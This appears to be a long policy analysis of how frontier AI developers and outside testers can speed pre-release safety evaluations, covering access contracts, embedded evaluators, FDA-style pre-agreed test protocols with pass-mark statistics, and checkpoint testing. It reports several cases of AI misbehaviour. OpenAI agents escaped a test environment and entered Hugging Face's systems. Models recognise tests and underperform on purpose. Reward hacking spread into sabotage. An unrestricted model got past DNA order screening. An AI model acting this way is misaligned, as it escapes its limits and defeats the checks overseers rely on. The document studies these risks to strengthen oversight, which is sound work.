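A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. If "several weeks" means three, a model that goes through all the tiers in turn needs five to seven weeks. The three working days that UK AISI had with Claude Opus 4.6 would barely cover the automated tests of the lightest tier, without the quality checks. The institute called the tiers its ideal end state and left open whether a lighter tier can reliably replace a heavier one. Models and tools have changed a lot since then, so the durations may have too. The tiers still show that an access agreement should include an option to extend. A tester who finds something alarming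 on day four needs more access at once, which a fixed seven-day window doesn't allow.

AEF-1, a standard from an association of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for outside evaluations that any developer and tester can write into a contract. Its 20 business days would cover UK AISI's light and standard tiers at their slowest, but not all three tiers in sequence. A developer that adopted the standard would at least have to put a number of days in the contract, and the public descriptions of the CAISI agreements don't include one.

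A signed agreement with one government may not hold if another government objects, as the White House's request to let US agencies test before UK AISI showed. Politico reported the request on 24 September 2026, and a British official then confirmed it to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, in Business Standard). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic, which had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, said the model was available only to a set of US organizations.

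Suppose the US agencies take their full window of about 21 working days and UK AISI needs ten. Testing would take about 21 working days in parallel or 31 in sequence. The ten extra days would add no evidence, except that UK AISI could in principle learn from the American results.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries Reuters' account, to which the White House and the two companies had not responded. Parallel testing is possible again, but a developer planning a launch during the weeks the request was in force would have had to reschedule. A standing agreement can't prevent such a request, but it can state in advance whether the developer will postpone the release or go ahead without the second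 government's results.

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer continuously, so they already have accounts, equipment and contacts when a new model arrives. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them mainly on safety grounds. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company long before release. Some risks depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which a tester who has only the model can't examine.

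Anthropic announced its first embedded team on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally intends to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify doing so.

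Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR may object to them in public without revealing the content. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, as NDTV reports:

- At the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is here.
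- At the second tier, they receive more information and publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- At the third tier they have employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is here.

Since then METR has published reviews of two other chapters of the August report, on 20 October and 5 November, both at least seven weeks after the report appeared. METR was already reviewing such reports before the team moved in, so the interval may shrink. But a written judgment can still take a long time even when access takes no time to arrange, so a developer that wanted to wait for one before release would need a shorter kind of review.

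On 16 November, OpenAI announced that four organizations would take on narrower tasks. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them during training, evaluations and internal use. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a group that studies AI behavior, will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire will monitor training with tools that analyze a model's internals.

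Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much an access agreement has to specify. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because a finding is unfavorable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo may speak only to approved OpenAI employees. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can tell readers so. Each attestation could cause a delay, so a contract of this kind needs a deadline for each one.

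In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The projects are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and no project checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's pledge. The criticism seems fair when OpenAI's terms are compared with Anthropic's. The work most relevant to release timing has not begun, but Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform release decisions.

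Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety alongside new internal teams. CNA also lists a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. The auditors may therefore start a month before the standards are settled. Four weeks is also a short time to hire an auditor, judging by how long the embedded teams took. OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and other companies may likewise count evaluators they already have. An auditor who reviews controls won't necessarily test new models, so hiring one by 31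 December may not help with testing the next release.

### The price of being close

Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff may adopt their assumptions. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who hopes for a second contract has a reason to be agreeable. Rotating staff would help. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which address the risk that evaluators will try to please a developer they hope to work for.

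Goodfire's findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is not an outside check on their release.

Control over publication is harder to fix, because the deepest access produces the evidence a company least wants to show. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence appears with them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If the methods were mature, readers could accept an auditor's verdict without seeing the evidence, but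 for now they would have to trust the auditor's judgment. Apollo has the right to explain how redactions weaken its conclusions, which helps readers decide how much to trust them but doesn't let anyone repeat the analysis.

Access is also easy to withdraw because it depends on contracts and pledges, and the White House's request shows that pressure to withdraw it can come from outside the company as well. A notice period gives some protection, especially if testers keep access to a model they are already testing until they have reported.

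Finally, embedding ties up staff. METR keeps its six-person team at Anthropic behind an information barrier, so even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects secrets, but it makes the team members hard to replace or lend. Much of what they learn about one company's internal tools is also useless elsewhere.

Most of these drawbacks come from embedding testers, not from arranging access early. A developer that only wants to avoid waiting for contracts and accounts can sign standing agreements with outside testers and give up very little. Embedding is worth the drawbacks for questions about training and internal use, which an outside tester with a finished model can't answer.

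### What to sign and what to rehearse

The signed agreement should contain:

- the level of access for each kind of test, the minimum number of working days, the notice before delivery, and an option to extend after a worrying result
- a closed list of reasons for redaction, a deadline for the developer's reply, and the tester's right to describe what it could not see
- approval of the tester's security, with a renewal date and a procedure for breaches
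- reserved computing for each day of testing
- a named contact and a deputy on each side, and a person who can settle disputes within a day or two
- for classified work, the names of cleared people, the approved room and machines, and the unclassified form for results
- what the developer will do if one government asks to test before another
- a notice period for ending access

The rehearsal should use a model that is already on the market. The tester connects through the same private route that the new model will use, runs the whole harness and checks that the scores make sense. The parties record the time from the request to the first valid result. The tester then sends a made-up but alarming finding through the redaction process to the executive who would decide on a delay. If the exercise takes eight days, the next launch plan should allow eight days for these steps until someone has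 found out what took the time.

An agreement probably doesn't work in practice if the parties negotiate scope again for every model, or if the tester learns the launch date before it learns when access will start. Other bad signs are a contact who left months ago, cleared employees who have never been inside the approved room, and a contract in which the level of access is still "to be agreed". The strongest sign is that nobody can say when the rehearsal took place.

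## Agreeing on tests and pass marks before training ends

Agreeing on the tests while training is still running brings the release forward by ten working days in the invented example. Setting the pass mark before anyone knows the score also avoids bias, because people who know a score can usually find a reason to raise or lower the pass mark a little, and a developer near launch has a lot of money at stake.

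A pre-agreed protocol is a written plan of tests, pass marks and consequences that the parties settle before they know the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made similar agreements with drug companies since 1997, under a procedure called special protocol assessment.

### How the FDA agrees on a trial in advance

A drug company can spend years on a large trial, only to learn that the FDA wanted a different one. Congress created the procedure because companies feared that new staff or new thinking at the agency could bring new requirements long after a trial had begun, as Valentine and Varond (2016) explain in *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*. The agency's current guidance, FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), sets out the steps:

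1. The company normally meets the FDA to discuss the proposed trial and the questions it raises.
2. Before the trial starts, the company submits one complete protocol, background evidence and specific questions. The protocol covers who may take part, the dose, the endpoint (the measured outcome that decides whether the drug worked), the statistical analysis and the handling of missing data.
3. The FDA aims to reply within 45 calendar days. A revised protocol restarts the clock, and advice from outside experts can extend it.
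4. The FDA sends a letter that records what it agrees to and what it doesn't. A company that fails to get agreement can resubmit, ask for a meeting, or run the trial anyway.

An agreement binds the FDA only on the critical parts of the design, such as the endpoint and the planned analysis. It doesn't guarantee approval, because the FDA still judges the whole application. If the company departs from the protocol in a way that matters, the FDA is no longer bound.

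Once the trial has begun, there are two ways to change the agreement. Both sides can agree to the change in writing, or the director of the FDA's reviewing division can decide that a "substantial scientific issue" essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness has emerged since the trial began. Examples include a new safety concern, data that cast doubt on the endpoint, and the discovery that the company left out relevant facts. By 2016, the FDA had rescinded fewer than 1% of the more than 1,000 agreements it had made.

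Valentine and Varond thought the examples in the 2016 draft guidance left the FDA with almost unlimited discretion. They also warned that the process often runs late. BIO (2016), the biotechnology industry's trade body, asked the FDA to explain more fully what counts as a substantial scientific issue.

### The ANCHOR trial

The best-known rescission concerns Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug made by Amarin. In 2012 the FDA approved it for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin also wanted to sell it to people on statins whose triglycerides were lower but still high, between 200 and 499 milligrams per decilitre. In 2009 Amarin and the FDA had agreed on a trial for this group, called ANCHOR, whose main endpoint was a reduction in triglycerides. The trial met its main and secondary endpoints.

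Meanwhile, results from several other trials, some released after the FDA had signed the agreement, had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevents heart attacks and strokes. In 2013 the agency put the question to an advisory committee, which voted against approval. The FDA then rescinded the agreement and asked for evidence that Vascepa reduced cardiovascular events. Amarin's shares fell 15% after it disclosed the decision, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). The reviewing division declined to reinstate the agreement in January 2014, and the FDA's Office of New Drugs later denied an appeal, as BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update* reports.

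Nobody disputed that Vascepa lowered triglycerides in these patients. The opinion in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration*, a 2015 case about how Amarin could promote the drug, describes such agreements as obliging the FDA to approve a drug that meets the agreed benchmarks, but the FDA commits to much less in its own guidance. The FDA did approve Vascepa for reducing cardiovascular risk in 2019, after a longer trial that counted heart attacks and strokes directly.

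Amarin had done what it agreed to do, and the FDA had a good reason to stop relying on the result. The problem arose because the endpoint was a proxy for what doctors cared about. AI tests also rely on proxies, since testers can't let a model attack a real hospital to find out whether it would succeed. An agreement on a proxy therefore needs terms for setting it aside, and the parties should expect to use them occasionally.

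### Whether the agreements help

The available figures don't show that drugs with an agreement do better. Hay, Thomas, Craighead and colleagues (2014), in *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs*, tracked drug programmes from 2003 to 2011:

| | With an agreement | All drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in phase 3, the last large trials before an application | 60.0% of 110 | 60.1% of 975 |
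| Approval after an application | 80.0% of 45 | 83.2% of 659 |

With only 45 applications, the true rate behind the 80% could easily be anywhere from about 66% to 89%. The comparison is also biased against the agreements, because companies often seek them for more complex trials and less well understood diseases.

The study did not measure whether agreements saved time, but it found that the FDA approved only 57% of applications at the first review and that a first rejection delayed approval by an average of 15 months. Preventing one such rejection would save far more time than a 45-day review takes, but how often an agreement prevents one is unknown.

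### What an AI protocol has to fix

Comparisons between drug and AI regulation became common in Washington in 2026. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Mike Posner of New York University had proposed something similar. Both meant mandatory review before release. A pre-agreed protocol is a narrower idea, which a developer and a tester can use whether or not the law requires review.

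Two differences between AI models and drugs affect the design of the agreement. A drug has a known formula, whereas a model's behavior changes with further training, how people use it and the systems it connects to. The model may also not exist yet when the parties sign, so they have to guess how capable it will be.

The FDA's timetable of 45 calendar days doesn't transfer well either, because frontier models now come a month or two apart. A developer that negotiated every protocol from scratch at that speed would spend most of its time negotiating. Signing one protocol for a series of models and amending it when necessary makes more sense.

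The table shows what the protocol has to contain, with an invented example for a cyber test.

| Item | What the parties write down | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Who could do what harm, and with what resources | A small criminal group tells the model to break into a well-defended company network |
| Test set | The tasks, who writes them and who may see them | 131 unpublished simulated networks, 60 for the first batch and 71 in reserve |
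| Elicitation effort | The model version, tools, time per run and preparation | A version without refusals, standard hacking tools, 24 hours per run, and five days of tuning on practice networks |
| Number of runs | How many runs, and what makes one invalid | One run per network, repeated only if the test software crashes |
| Pass mark | What counts as a success for the model, and how many successes are too many | Reading a target file is a success. No successes in the first 60 runs clears the model |
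| Consequences | What the developer does after each possible result | If the model isn't cleared, the developer adds stronger safeguards and tests them before release |
| Reopening | Which events reopen the agreement, who decides and how fast | A new hacking tool doubles an older model's success rate; a named panel decides within three days |

Cyber tests are the easiest to write this way. Just Security argues that a model either exploits a vulnerability or doesn't, while tests of whether it could help build a biological weapon are much more contested. But even a cyber test needs a careful definition of success. For example, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. If a model in the invented test finds the contents of the target file in the scoring software, the tester and the developer could reasonably argue for different scores, so they should agree on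 which to use before either knows whom it favors.

The contract should set a minimum effort for elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a one-time attempt as a lower bound on what users may later achieve, because prompts and tools keep improving. If the contract instead caps the effort at five days of tuning, a tester who is still making progress on day five has to stop, and the score will understate the model's abilities.

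### A pass mark with numbers

Suppose the model fails all 60 runs. Its true success rate could still be above zero, because a model that succeeds only occasionally can fail 60 times in a row by chance. If each run is independent and has a success rate p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest success rate that the result leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

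The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical shortcut that puts the upper bound at roughly 3/n after n runs without a success. Here that is 3/60, or 5%.

One success in 60 runs raises the upper bound to 7.7%. The developer may call the success a fluke and ask for more runs, while the tester may think one break-in is enough. More runs can be fair, but only if the parties have planned for them. If they had planned 93 runs from the start, one success would still have kept the bound at 5%. Adding 33 runs only after a success in the original 60 gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would be cleared 7.3% of the time.

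A second batch of 71 runs solves the problem. The complete rule would be:

- No successes in 60 runs: the model is cleared for this threat.
- One success: the tester runs the 71 reserve networks, and a further success means that the model isn't cleared.
- Two or more successes in the first 60: the model isn't cleared.

Under this rule, a model with a true success rate of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of being cleared. The rule also produces false alarms: even if the parties would accept a true success rate of 1%, a model at that rate has a 55% chance of clearing the first batch and a 71% chance of being cleared overall. If they tested five separate threats this way, such a model would fail at least one of the tests about 82% of the time. The launch schedule should therefore include time for the second batch and for extra safeguards, since the developer will probably need them.

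The 5% upper bound assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester attacked only six networks, ten times each, and all ten attacks on a network always ended the same way, the 60 runs would count as only six independent runs, and the upper bound would rise to 39%. The invented protocol therefore specifies a new network for every run.

The parties also have to ask whether 5% is low enough. An attacker with a 5% success rate per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. To keep the chance of any success below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.05%, and showing that would take more than 5,800 runs without a success. This is rarely practical for tasks that last hours. The tester could instead check whether the model lacks some skill that the attack requires, or the developer could assume that the model has the ability and rely on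 its safeguards.

### What developers' frameworks already contain

Several large developers publish safety frameworks that contain parts of such a protocol. These frameworks name the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards and link test results to later decisions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks list the safeguards a developer must have once a model reaches a given capability, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

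OpenAI's framework specifies the threat and includes a kind of pass mark and a kind of reopening clause. It covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It describes tiers of ability for each type of risk. For example, a model reaches the second cyber tier if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgment.

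But OpenAI describes the tiers without naming tests or giving numbers of runs or scores, so outsiders can't check whether a pass mark has changed. The final decision is also a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. This flexibility is useful because tests can be faulty, and a rigid rule would clear a model that passed only because a test was broken. But a developer under commercial pressure can also use it to explain away a bad result.

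OpenAI reports that it has chosen to treat models as if they had crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. A protocol could let the developer make the outcome stricter at any time, but require the outside tester's written consent to relax it. The FDA's procedure mainly protects companies from a regulator that raises the standard. In AI the developer usually controls the release, so the protocol also has to prevent the developer from lowering the standard.

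### How an agreed test can go wrong

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and it can no longer distinguish between them. If the parties choose a test several months before training ends, it can become saturated before the model is finished. How much harm this does depends on how they use the score.

Suppose the parties agree that a model scoring below 60% on a biology test needs no further examination, and the new model scores 95%. It goes on to slower tests, which takes longer but is safe. Now suppose they agree to clear any model that scores no higher than its predecessor, which they have already judged safe. If both score 98%, the new model passes, although it may be far better at problems harder than any in the test. The parties should agree in advance on a harder test and the score at which they will use it.

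A protocol can also miss an ability that nobody thought to list. Some known risks don't have a pass mark yet. OpenAI, for instance, is still exploring how to assess harmful manipulation and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet, which is why Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated its testing window was shorter than the 12 days between its first checkpoint and the launch. An earlier agreement could have given Apollo more time, but it couldn't have included experiments that Apollo didn't yet know it would need. The protocol should therefore list "no assessment" as a possible result and specify a consequence, such as an extension or a smaller first release, so that the launch doesn't go ahead by default as it did here.

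Training toward a known test is a more familiar problem, but its effect depends on the kind of test. On an ordinary benchmark, a model that has seen the questions scores too high. On a test for dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score, so it might train the model to fail those particular questions while most of the underlying skill remains. On a propensity test, the developer might train the model to behave well in the known scenarios. All of this can happen unintentionally, because published test questions easily end up in training data.

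Testers can check for this by writing new questions to the same specification. If a model scores 60% on 100 published questions about dangerous biology and 80% on 100 new ones, the 20-point gap is more than three times its standard error of 6.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The testers still have to make sure that the new questions aren't easier.

Finally, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, for example by hiding an ability or acting more honestly than usual. OpenAI includes this behavior in its tiers for loss of control. At the first tier, a model can understand that it is being evaluated if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. At the second, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, so ordinary tests would be least reliable for the models that most need testing.

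The protocol can at least require that a result count as no assessment if the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test in most runs, however well the model behaved. Such remarks weaken a result even when they are less common. Suppose a model behaves well in all 60 runs of an honesty test but mentions a possible test in its reasoning in 24 of them. Excluding those leaves 36 runs and raises the upper bound on the rate of dishonest behavior from about 5% to 8%. Even this is optimistic, because the model may have recognized other tests without writing it down.

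### Private questions, free time and expiry dates

Private test items are the best protection against training to the test. The developer agrees to a description of the tasks and sees some examples, but only the tester has the actual test items. This differs from the FDA's practice, in which the company writes the protocol and knows all of it. That does little harm because a company can't train a drug to pass its trial.

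Private test tasks become less private as they are used. Unless the tester runs the model on its own machines, the tasks pass through the developer's systems and may remain in its logs. The contract should forbid the developer from training on them, and the tester should replace the most revealing tasks after testing each model. Experts need a long time to write good tasks, so someone has to pay for a steady supply. Keeping tasks private also does little to stop a model from recognizing a test, since a new task can look just as artificial as an old one.

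The testers also need unscripted time to look for abilities that nobody listed. In a 20-day test, the parties might reserve four days for the testers to follow up anything odd. This work can't have a pass mark, but the parties can agree on what happens if the testers find something. For example, if they find a plausible route to severe harm that the protocol doesn't cover, they get five more days and the developer waits for their report. Without a limit on the extension, the developer would fear an open-ended delay and probably refuse to reserve the time. The four days also need to be protected from the planned tests, which tend to overrun.

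An expiry date forces the parties to review the protocol before it is badly out of date. Six months seems reasonable while developers release models every month or two, with an earlier end if a model saturates one of the main tests. The parties should renew the protocol between launches, or a release will have to wait for the negotiation. If the protocol expires before they renew it, the developer still shouldn't be able to release without one. A sensible default is to keep the old tests and give the testers extra days for unplanned work.

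Some signs of a failing protocol are easy to see from outside. The parties may renegotiate it at every launch, or the pass mark may change the week the results arrive. A test that every model passes by a wide margin may be too lenient. If no model has passed a test for a year, the result no longer helps the parties decide, and they could save time by assuming the next model will fail too.

### Agreeing on a classified test

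The case for keeping test items private is even stronger when the tasks could help an attacker. But because the cyber benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, a developer without cleared staff can't know what it has agreed to, plan for the required score, or object that a task is broken. The public can't tell whether the test is demanding or whether officials changed the threshold for a favored company.

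Most of a protocol can be public. The number of runs, the rule for a second batch, the consequences and the deadline reveal nothing about how to attack a network. The pass mark is usually harmless too, because an attacker learns very little from knowing that a model must fail 60 times in a row. The tasks must stay secret, as must some descriptions of the threat, such as those that identify a weakness in a particular weapon. Cleared representatives of the developer and the government can agree on those parts separately.

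The FDA also keeps much of its procedure confidential. It generally closes advisory committee discussions of a protocol to the public, and it protects trade secrets. But the company knows what it has signed. A developer whose model is tested on a classified benchmark needs at least one cleared employee who can read the scoring rules and challenge a faulty task, even if that person never sees the full test set.

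The government could publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed tasks and scoring rules before testing starts, to show that nobody changed them afterward. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. A cleared auditor could later recompute the hash to confirm that the files are the same. The hash wouldn't show that the tasks were any good, so the auditor should also run them on an older model whose abilities are well known.

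## Testing checkpoints while the model is still being trained

Once a standing access agreement and a pre-agreed protocol are in place, the longest step left in the invented example is the 20 working days of capability tests. Testers can run these tests on a checkpoint before training ends.

Testers who need 20 working days must have a checkpoint four weeks before training ends if they are to finish on the day it ends. When releases are only a month or two apart, that checkpoint may come from early in post-training, when the model still has a lot to learn. Starting earlier saves more time but means relying on an older checkpoint. Shorter tests can start later. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that developers can complete a relative assessment within days, and that a bottleneck assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying.

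### Which checkpoints to test

| Checkpoint | What testers can learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late pretraining | Whether the model knows more than its predecessor about, say, virology | It follows instructions badly and can hardly use tools, and its behavior is no guide to the final model's |
| Early post-training | A first estimate of skills such as hacking or planning experiments, and any gross mistakes in training | Its behavior is erratic and its skills are still growing |
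| Late post-training | Capability close to the final model's, and propensities that may last if little else changes | Little time remains to fix anything, and the filters may not be ready |
| A version of any of these with safeguards removed | The ability a user could reach by getting past the refusals | It gives no evidence about the released model's behavior or safeguards, and a thief could misuse it at once |

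To remove the safeguards, the developer has to switch off the filters around the model and also train the model further to undo its learned refusals. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filters off, the model still refused so many steps of a protein-design workflow that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from that test.

Two months later OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol with no learned refusals. One task was to get around the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate refused outright. The railfree version found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening system in the large majority of attempts.

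### Why capability results last longer

Training mostly adds abilities. If a checkpoint can break into a test network, the final model probably can too, so the developer can start on stronger safeguards straight away. A checkpoint's failure is much weaker evidence that the final model will fail, because the model may learn the missing skill later in training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that some snapshots (its word for checkpoints) did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic cautiously gave its decision-makers the scores of all the snapshots. The highest score can overstate a model's ability, which is the safer error when the ability is dangerous. If five snapshots are equally able and each snapshot's score has a standard error of three points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high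 on average.

Propensities can change in either direction, sometimes quickly. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests for other bad behavior, such as sabotage. Testing a checkpoint from shortly before that point would not have revealed the problem. Because the researchers chose tasks that a model could cheat on, the experiment shows that such a change is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

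Safeguard results are the least likely to hold for the released model, because further training also changes which requests the model refuses. SecureBio ran its refusal benchmark on the GPT-5.5 checkpoint with the filters off, and concluded that it couldn't tell from the score how accurately the released product would refuse requests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio assessed the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group.

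A developer can try to predict the final model's abilities before training ends. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports on reinforcement-learning runs that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). Performance followed S-shaped curves, and with a stable training method the early part of a very long run predicted the rest well. But these predictions were of scores on problems like the ones the model was training on, not of real-world abilities such as helping a novice make a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum says that nobody can yet reliably predict how gains on a particular benchmark translate into real-world abilities. Such predictions can help a developer decide when to test, but they are too weak to replace the test.

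### Choosing the trigger points

A trigger point is a moment, fixed in advance, at which testing has to happen. Without one, testers get a checkpoint when somebody finds it convenient, and near a launch this tends to mean late. The procedure could look like this:

1. Decide which models to test. Some developers set a threshold of training compute (the total amount of calculation) below which a model skips these assessments, with exceptions for specialized models such as those trained on biological sequences.
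2. Fix regular test dates by compute and by time. The developer might test after every tenth of the planned compute or every two weeks, whichever comes first.
3. Run cheap automated tests at each of these points, and have the results go to the outside testers as well as to the developer's own staff.
4. Start the costly tests, such as expert attacks and studies with human volunteers, once an automated score reaches an agreed level.
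5. Test on certain events whatever the scores: the start of a new stage of post-training, a major change in training data, and the day before many employees get access.

Using compute alone to decide when to test can miss large gains in post-training, where a small share of the total compute can add a lot of skill. Using time alone can also miss gains if the developer suddenly doubles the number of chips. The automated scores can reveal some of these gains, but only if the test is still hard enough to show improvement.

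An unexpectedly low score should also be investigated. The Forum notes that the test setup may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming. If a checkpoint scores 45% and its successor scores 20%, somebody should read the transcripts before anyone treats the lower score as reassuring.

OpenAI used a trigger based on a score that takes little effort to produce for GPT-5.5, although it compared finished models rather than checkpoints. It decided beforehand to investigate further if the score on a set of biochemistry tests jumped by 30%. GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored 30.97% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, so the trigger didn't fire. The more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. OpenAI measured the jump in percentage points, and Pro gained about 8. Relative to the old score, Pro's gain was 27%, close to the limit. A rule like this should specify which measure it uses. A 30-point trigger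 also seems high when the starting score is 31%, since the model could nearly double its score without setting it off.

A trigger is only useful if testers are free when it fires. The developer can warn them when a score gets close to the trigger, and the contract can reserve staff for a range of dates. The protocol also has to specify what happens during the costly test, because the developer will usually want to keep training.

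### Setting the safety buffer

The score that starts the costly tests has to be well below the score thought dangerous. The gap between them is the safety buffer, which has three parts:

safety buffer = expected growth before the next test + elicitation shortfall + measurement error

action score = dangerous score − safety buffer

Expected growth is how much the model may improve before the next test. The elicitation shortfall is how much higher the model would have scored with better prompts, tools or extra training. Measurement error is the chance variation in the score, which would have been slightly different with another set of tasks.

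The following numbers are invented. Every three weeks, a developer runs an automated test with 200 hacking tasks, and experts consider a score of 60% dangerous.

- Expected growth is 9 points, the largest three-week gain during the previous model's training.
- The elicitation shortfall is 7 points, because two more weeks of work on prompts and tools raised the previous model's score by that much.
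- Measurement error is 6 points. At a score of 38%, the standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% margin of 5.6 points, which the developer rounds up.

The buffer is 22 points, so the action score is 38%. Suppose the checkpoints score as follows:

| Week | Measured score | Score plus buffer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 47% | Training continues |
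| 3 | 31% | 53% | Training continues |
| 6 | 40% | 62% | The costly tests begin |

In week 6 the model probably isn't dangerous. With full elicitation it might score 47%. But it could gain another 9 points by week 9, and if the measurement was also too low by chance, its score would then be above 60%.

Testing every week would reduce expected growth between tests to about 3 points and the buffer to 16, which would raise the action score, at which the expensive tests begin, from 38% to 44%. Running the cheap tests more often therefore reduces the need for expensive ones. If a new training method doubled the three-week growth to 18 points, the buffer would be 31 points and the action score 29%, and the developer should have begun the expensive tests in week 3.

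The growth term must be larger if the developer's only response is a four-week test and training continues meanwhile, because the model keeps improving until the result arrives. At 3 points a week, this adds 12 points to the original buffer and lowers the action score to 26%. The developer can keep the action score higher by tightening security and limiting internal access on the day the model reaches it, without waiting for the test result.

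The elicitation term is the hardest to estimate because the developer has to infer it from older models, and a new model may gain more from good tools than its predecessor did. Adding all three terms in full is cautious, since all three are unlikely to reach their worst case at once. That caution seems reasonable when an alarm only starts a test, but less so when it stops training.

Published error margins are often too small for this purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) explains that its confidence intervals cover the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems, but not all the variation between problems. The intervals can be much too narrow for small tests and for scores close to 0% or 100%.

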